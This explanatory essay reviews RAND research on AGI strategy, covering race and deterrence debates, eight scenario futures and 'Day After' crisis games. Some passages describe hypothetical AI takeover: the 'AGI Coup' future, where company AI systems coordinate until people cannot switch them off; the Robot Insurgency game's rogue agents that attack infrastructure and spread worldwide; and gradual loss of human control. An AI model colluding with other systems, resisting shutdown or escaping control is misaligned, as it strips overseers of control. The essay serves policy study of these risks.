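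Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if others did. In 2025, external testing before a model's release often took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He acknowledges that some of that change came from better testing procedures. He fears several kinds of crisis, including a "flash war" in which automated weapons escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

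Kreps's argument depends heavily on governments seeing one another's progress. She assumes moderate transparency, such as published test results and visible computing facilities, but admits that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage. A fierce race would strengthen that worry. A fast race might be stabilizing if it were open, but the conditions that make it fast also give countries reasons to hide their progress. Brundage has better evidence, though it mostly concerns how companies behave, and corner-cutting at a company is very different from war.

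Fearon doubts that winning the race would bring the military dominance people fear. Even a huge economic lead would not make it safe to conquer a nuclear-armed country. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To overcome that protection, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed practically all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test. The other side could add decoys, hide its weapons better or deliver them by ship instead of missile.

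This is a strong argument against expecting AGI to make conquest easy. It is less reassuring about the years in which countries try to restore their defenses, and Fearon accepts that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. Even if the argument is right, leaders may believe the opposite, and Mueller points out that a country might attack its rival's AI program because it wrongly expects to lose everything. He is fairly optimistic that countries can deter such attacks, since leaders usually avoid wars when the harm to their own country is obvious. He worries more about small or secret attacks, such as sabotage, where the attacker hopes to avoid blame. He adds that China might not attack at all if it thinks it can copy American advances and use them better.

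Vaynman and Volpe look for a way to limit the competition. They argue that ordinary arms control would work badly because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes, and inspectors would have to see trade and military secrets to tell the two uses apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizably separate, for instance through distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. The proposal depends on their expectation that no country will gain a long, decisive lead, because a government that expected such a lead would have much less reason to join.

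### The Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for a government that doesn't know which of these views is right. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options as possible open afterward. They reject an all-out race based on the assumption that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, but they do not propose restricting AI progress either.

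The name seems to come from nuclear strategy, where a force that can "ride out" an attack and still retaliate has less reason to fire first. Mueller had already favored this kind of protection in the Perry World House collection. Backup facilities and better cybersecurity make an attack less attractive without threatening anyone. But they can slow companies down, and he warned that companies might resist the expense unless convinced of the need.

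Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known alternative to Rideout, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, countries would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by sabotaging its projects, and the expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage anyone from trying. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the center's project on stability, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither could be sure when the other had reached the point that justified an attack. In Mazarr's view, each would therefore watch the other anxiously, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

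Mazarr's own proposal is close to Rideout. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while the United States improves its intelligence, keeps up in AI development and makes society more resilient. He justifies this mainly by predicting that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so nobody will get a single chance to dominate. That prediction is his most vulnerable assumption, because progress could become much less gradual if AI begins to do most AI research in 2027. Mazarr does allow for sudden shocks and says resilience would help absorb them.

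An unsigned blog critique of Rideout, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), makes the same point, that a country might survive the transition only to find that a self-improving AI had put its rival permanently ahead. The critic also says that Frelinger and Mueller propose a national intelligence center for AI, and finds it inconsistent to trust that center to spot dangerous uses of AI while doubting that anyone can detect approaching AGI. This objection is weaker, because spies can sometimes identify a particular weapon program even when they can't say how generally intelligent its software is.

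The worry about falling permanently behind is more serious, because resilience cannot guarantee that a country keeps up. But Rideout doesn't require the United States to stop developing AI, and racing harder wouldn't guarantee a lead. The choice between them depends a lot on how much a small lead would be worth. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that lost the race, Rideout looks like the better choice.

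### Finding common ground

Rideout is about surviving the transition. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) asks what would have to be true for humanity to benefit from AI at all, and names two prerequisites. People need to live alongside AI in a way that leaves them real power to make their own choices, and competing countries need a security system stable enough to give them the chance to build that way of life. Because these prerequisites depend on each other, the paper treats AI safety and great-power rivalry together.

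The agency condition covers both an AI that escapes its creators and a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions they used to make themselves. One of the paper's authors, Benjamin Boudreaux, has worked with the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon to model how this gradual loss might happen, as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes. Because a society could give up its agency without a war, a weapon or a disobedient machine, the five hard problems allow for this danger but do not name it.

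Yuan (2026), of Fudan University, introduced a Chinese version of the paper and highlighted the idea that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This shared interest is a more promising basis for talks than asking either country to accept the other's lead, but governments that both want to avoid disaster can still disagree about who should make the first concession.

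The two camps that Predd and his co-authors hope to bring together, those who want rapid progress and those who fear extinction, could also both accept the two prerequisites and still disagree about pace. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is the main threat to American self-determination will want to go faster, while someone who fears losing control of AI will want to slow down, and each can cite the same prerequisites in support.

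## How the center studies possible futures: scenarios and crisis games

The dispute over pace depends on beliefs about the future that nobody can check yet, such as how quickly China will advance or whether people will keep control of AI. Researchers can study such questions with a forecast, a scenario or a game. A forecast gives the likelihood of an event or when it will probably happen, as in Negele and colleagues' estimate of when AGI will arrive. A scenario describes one possible future, without assigning it a probability, in enough detail for readers to see what would have to be true for it to happen. In a game, players decide what to do in a scenario, and researchers record what they chose and why.

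The center uses games heavily, but RAND also has a long history with scenarios. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues credit strategists such as Herman Kahn of RAND with pioneering scenario analysis in the 1960s. Shell later made the technique famous by using it to get through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

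### Eight futures for a world with AGI

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, applied this kind of analysis to AGI. They justify it partly by citing the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". RAND credits the report to the Technology and Security Policy Center, which also housed the AGI initiative, but does not mention the initiative. The report therefore seems closely related to the work of Predd's center rather than part of it, although Gregory Smith, who co-wrote it, also helped write the center's reports on crisis games.

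Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They chose futures that would have large effects, even if they seemed unlikely, because a small chance of catastrophe can be worth preparing for.

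The eight futures differ in who gains power and in whether one actor leads or several compete closely:

| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

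How centralized AGI development becomes depends largely on cost. If AGI requires enormous data centers and scarce chips, only a few companies and countries can build it. If a breakthrough makes it cheap, or if someone steals or publishes the finished models, AGI spreads more widely. Governments can also influence this, for example by restricting chip exports.

In two of the futures, both the United States and its rivals lose power. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap enough for companies, criminals and political radicals to use freely, and governments exhaust themselves trying to cope. In the AGI Coup, a few rich companies race ahead with inadequate safeguards, and their AI systems coordinate with one another until people depend on them too much to turn them off. Concentrating AGI in a few hands might prevent the Wild Frontier, but it would not by itself prevent the AGI Coup.

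The two futures that favor the United States differ in whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the Multilateral Coalition, defenses keep pace, so the United States and its allies can let the technology spread among themselves. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control of its development.

The report's discussion of the assumptions behind each future is probably its most useful part. For example, the Multilateral Coalition depends on AI leadership bringing geopolitical power, but Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that copies quickly might do just as well. A reader who thinks copying will be easy therefore has reason to consider this hopeful future less likely.

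The labels are less reliable. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter that introduced the report, described the Corked Bottle as a future in which the world halts AGI development by multiple actors. In the report itself, the United States and China sign a treaty after a serious accident and then quietly continue their work. Cold War 2 counts as a gain for US adversaries because the United States loses its lead, even though the two countries end up roughly equal.

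Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth possible outcome, in which the United States and its rivals both gain power over everyone else, but they include it in the first two because such gains tend to favor one side. This simplification is reasonable for officials in Washington but a serious omission for readers in Europe or India. Pavel and colleagues also warn that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have focused too much on the technology and too little on other influences on events.

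### How a Day After game works

The center uses crisis games to study what officials should do on a particular day, a question that long-run scenarios leave open. It adapted the games from a RAND method called "The Day After...". RAND had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation by 1995, when the US secretary of defense set up a board on information warfare, which includes attacks on computer networks. To support the board, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, ran a game six times in five months with players from government and industry. The game was about a future conflict in which Iran opposed the United States and its allies. They thought the method suited a subject that was new, technical and unfamiliar to most policymakers, and AGI fits that description at least as well.

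The center runs its version on a platform called Infinite Potential. A game takes two hours and involves 10 to 16 people, who do not have to prepare. In many games the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president. Each player represents the interests of one office but does not have to imitate the person who holds it. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. Some groups skip these roles and draw on their own experience.

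The designers set each crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and assume that the world otherwise resembles today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis that has already begun, using invented intelligence and public reports. The players ask questions, discuss objectives and options, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them what they think of their earlier decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working backward from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

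A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgments that players' decisions depended on (which they call "key issues"), the capabilities players wished they had, and the response plans, or "playbooks", that someone should write in advance. If players keep arguing about who launched a cyberattack, for instance, the key issue is the attacker's identity, the missing capability is a quick way to trace the attack, and the playbook might cover how to shut down vulnerable systems safely. The analysts also include needs that a discussion only implied, which takes some judgment.

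### Two Moonshots

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support, saying that it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI. That turn has seemed less far-fetched since OpenAI's president made a similar claim in September 2026.

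The players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They also had to decide how much to help American companies. Predd and colleagues, who reported on six runs of the game, found that players often favored more investment and looser energy regulation. Players also saw ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

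The disagreements were mostly about China. Players who worried more about falling behind wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players' sense of urgency depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected it to give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

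Some needs came up repeatedly despite these disagreements. Rich Girven, who works on the games at RAND, listed them in the center's newsletter: credible technical verification, a way for the government to work with leading AI companies, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act fast. Verification is arguably the most important, because a government that can't tell whether a company has built AGI has to rely on the company's own account. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in other RAND exercises, where governments depended on what developers chose to share. The paper suggests using public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information.

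### What happened in the other games

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack targets vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

Smith and colleagues ran this game four times in 2025 and found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. Preparing for a confrontation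 with China while seeking its close cooperation would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response.

The players found some measures that would help no matter who was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might have been compromised. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI before any crisis. They were less sure how to fight the AI itself, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some players compared this to civil defense, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

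In the Viral Uplift scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. The players debated whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help in a natural outbreak, so the recommendation doesn't depend much on how likely the scenario is.

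The largest of these reports, which Sytsma and three RAND colleagues published in November 2026, covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about business and civil society. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers so fast that existing safety nets would fail. Because the games were about severe economic disruption, these warnings are better evidence that players thought current programs inadequate for such a shock than that the shock is coming.

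By October 2025, according to Girven, the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios. These took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people per two-hour game. By 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* put the number of simulations in the "hundreds". The four reports described here cover only 46 games. Many of the others may have been mainly for training, since RAND also promotes the games as a way for policymakers, companies and foreign partners to practice making decisions in a crisis.

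### What the games are good evidence for

Nobody has data on how governments handle an AGI crisis, because there has never been one. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful here because they help researchers identify which factors matter when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem relate. A game can also expose a gap in planning even if its scenario never happens. For example, when players in Robot Insurgency tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing more specific. A better list would be useful in many kinds of cyberattack.

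It is harder to learn from a game what a real government would do. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 played in the same group. The other three groups were mostly analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or who had shown an interest in AI, and some from agencies that AGI might affect. A real Principals Committee could easily include people who have barely thought about the subject. In a two-hour meeting of a dozen people, each also has less than ten minutes to speak after the briefings.

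The designers' choices also influence the results. In Molander and colleagues' 1995 game, players liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure" that would keep the country running during an attack, but the designers had put that idea into the game. They broadly agreed that shutting down infrastructure would not be an effective defense. In 2025, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, though they doubted that the government could do it. Opinions may have changed since 1995, but the later players also faced a scenario in which machines were killing people.

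In Two Moonshots the designers script China's actions, so the game also can't show how Beijing would respond to American threats or offers. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' own game, Intelligence Rising, participants play both countries and AI companies, so each side has to react to the other, but this doesn't show how real Chinese officials would behave either. After 43 games, the researchers concluded that races are destabilizing and cooperation is difficult, and they became more worried about war. However, their findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, whereas RAND has notes from each session.

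Repeating a game helps with only some of these problems. If 20 groups ask for the same capability, the request probably doesn't reflect just one forceful player's preference, but the groups may all be reacting to the same detail in the script. Smith and colleagues also changed the game slightly between its four runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs were not identical. They have proposed giving future players a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to identify an attacker, to see whether it helps. That would be closer to an experiment, especially if they kept everything else the same.

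For now, the games are more persuasive when combined with other evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and a literature review to study how businesses and civil society could reduce risks from AI. Interviews can show whether a proposal that sounded good in a game would work in a company.

### Have the games changed any government's plans?

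RAND's published accounts of the games do not name any government plan, budget or procedure that changed because of them. Smith and colleagues describe more games and analysis as the next steps. The games may still have had some influence, since serving officials took part in Robot Insurgency and could have taken ideas back to their agencies. RAND invited people from the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Outsiders would struggle to trace any effect, because crisis plans are often secret and officials rarely say where an idea came from.

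Canada's government was more formally involved in a similar effort. In spring 2025 its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but it doesn't report that Canada changed any plans because of the exercise.
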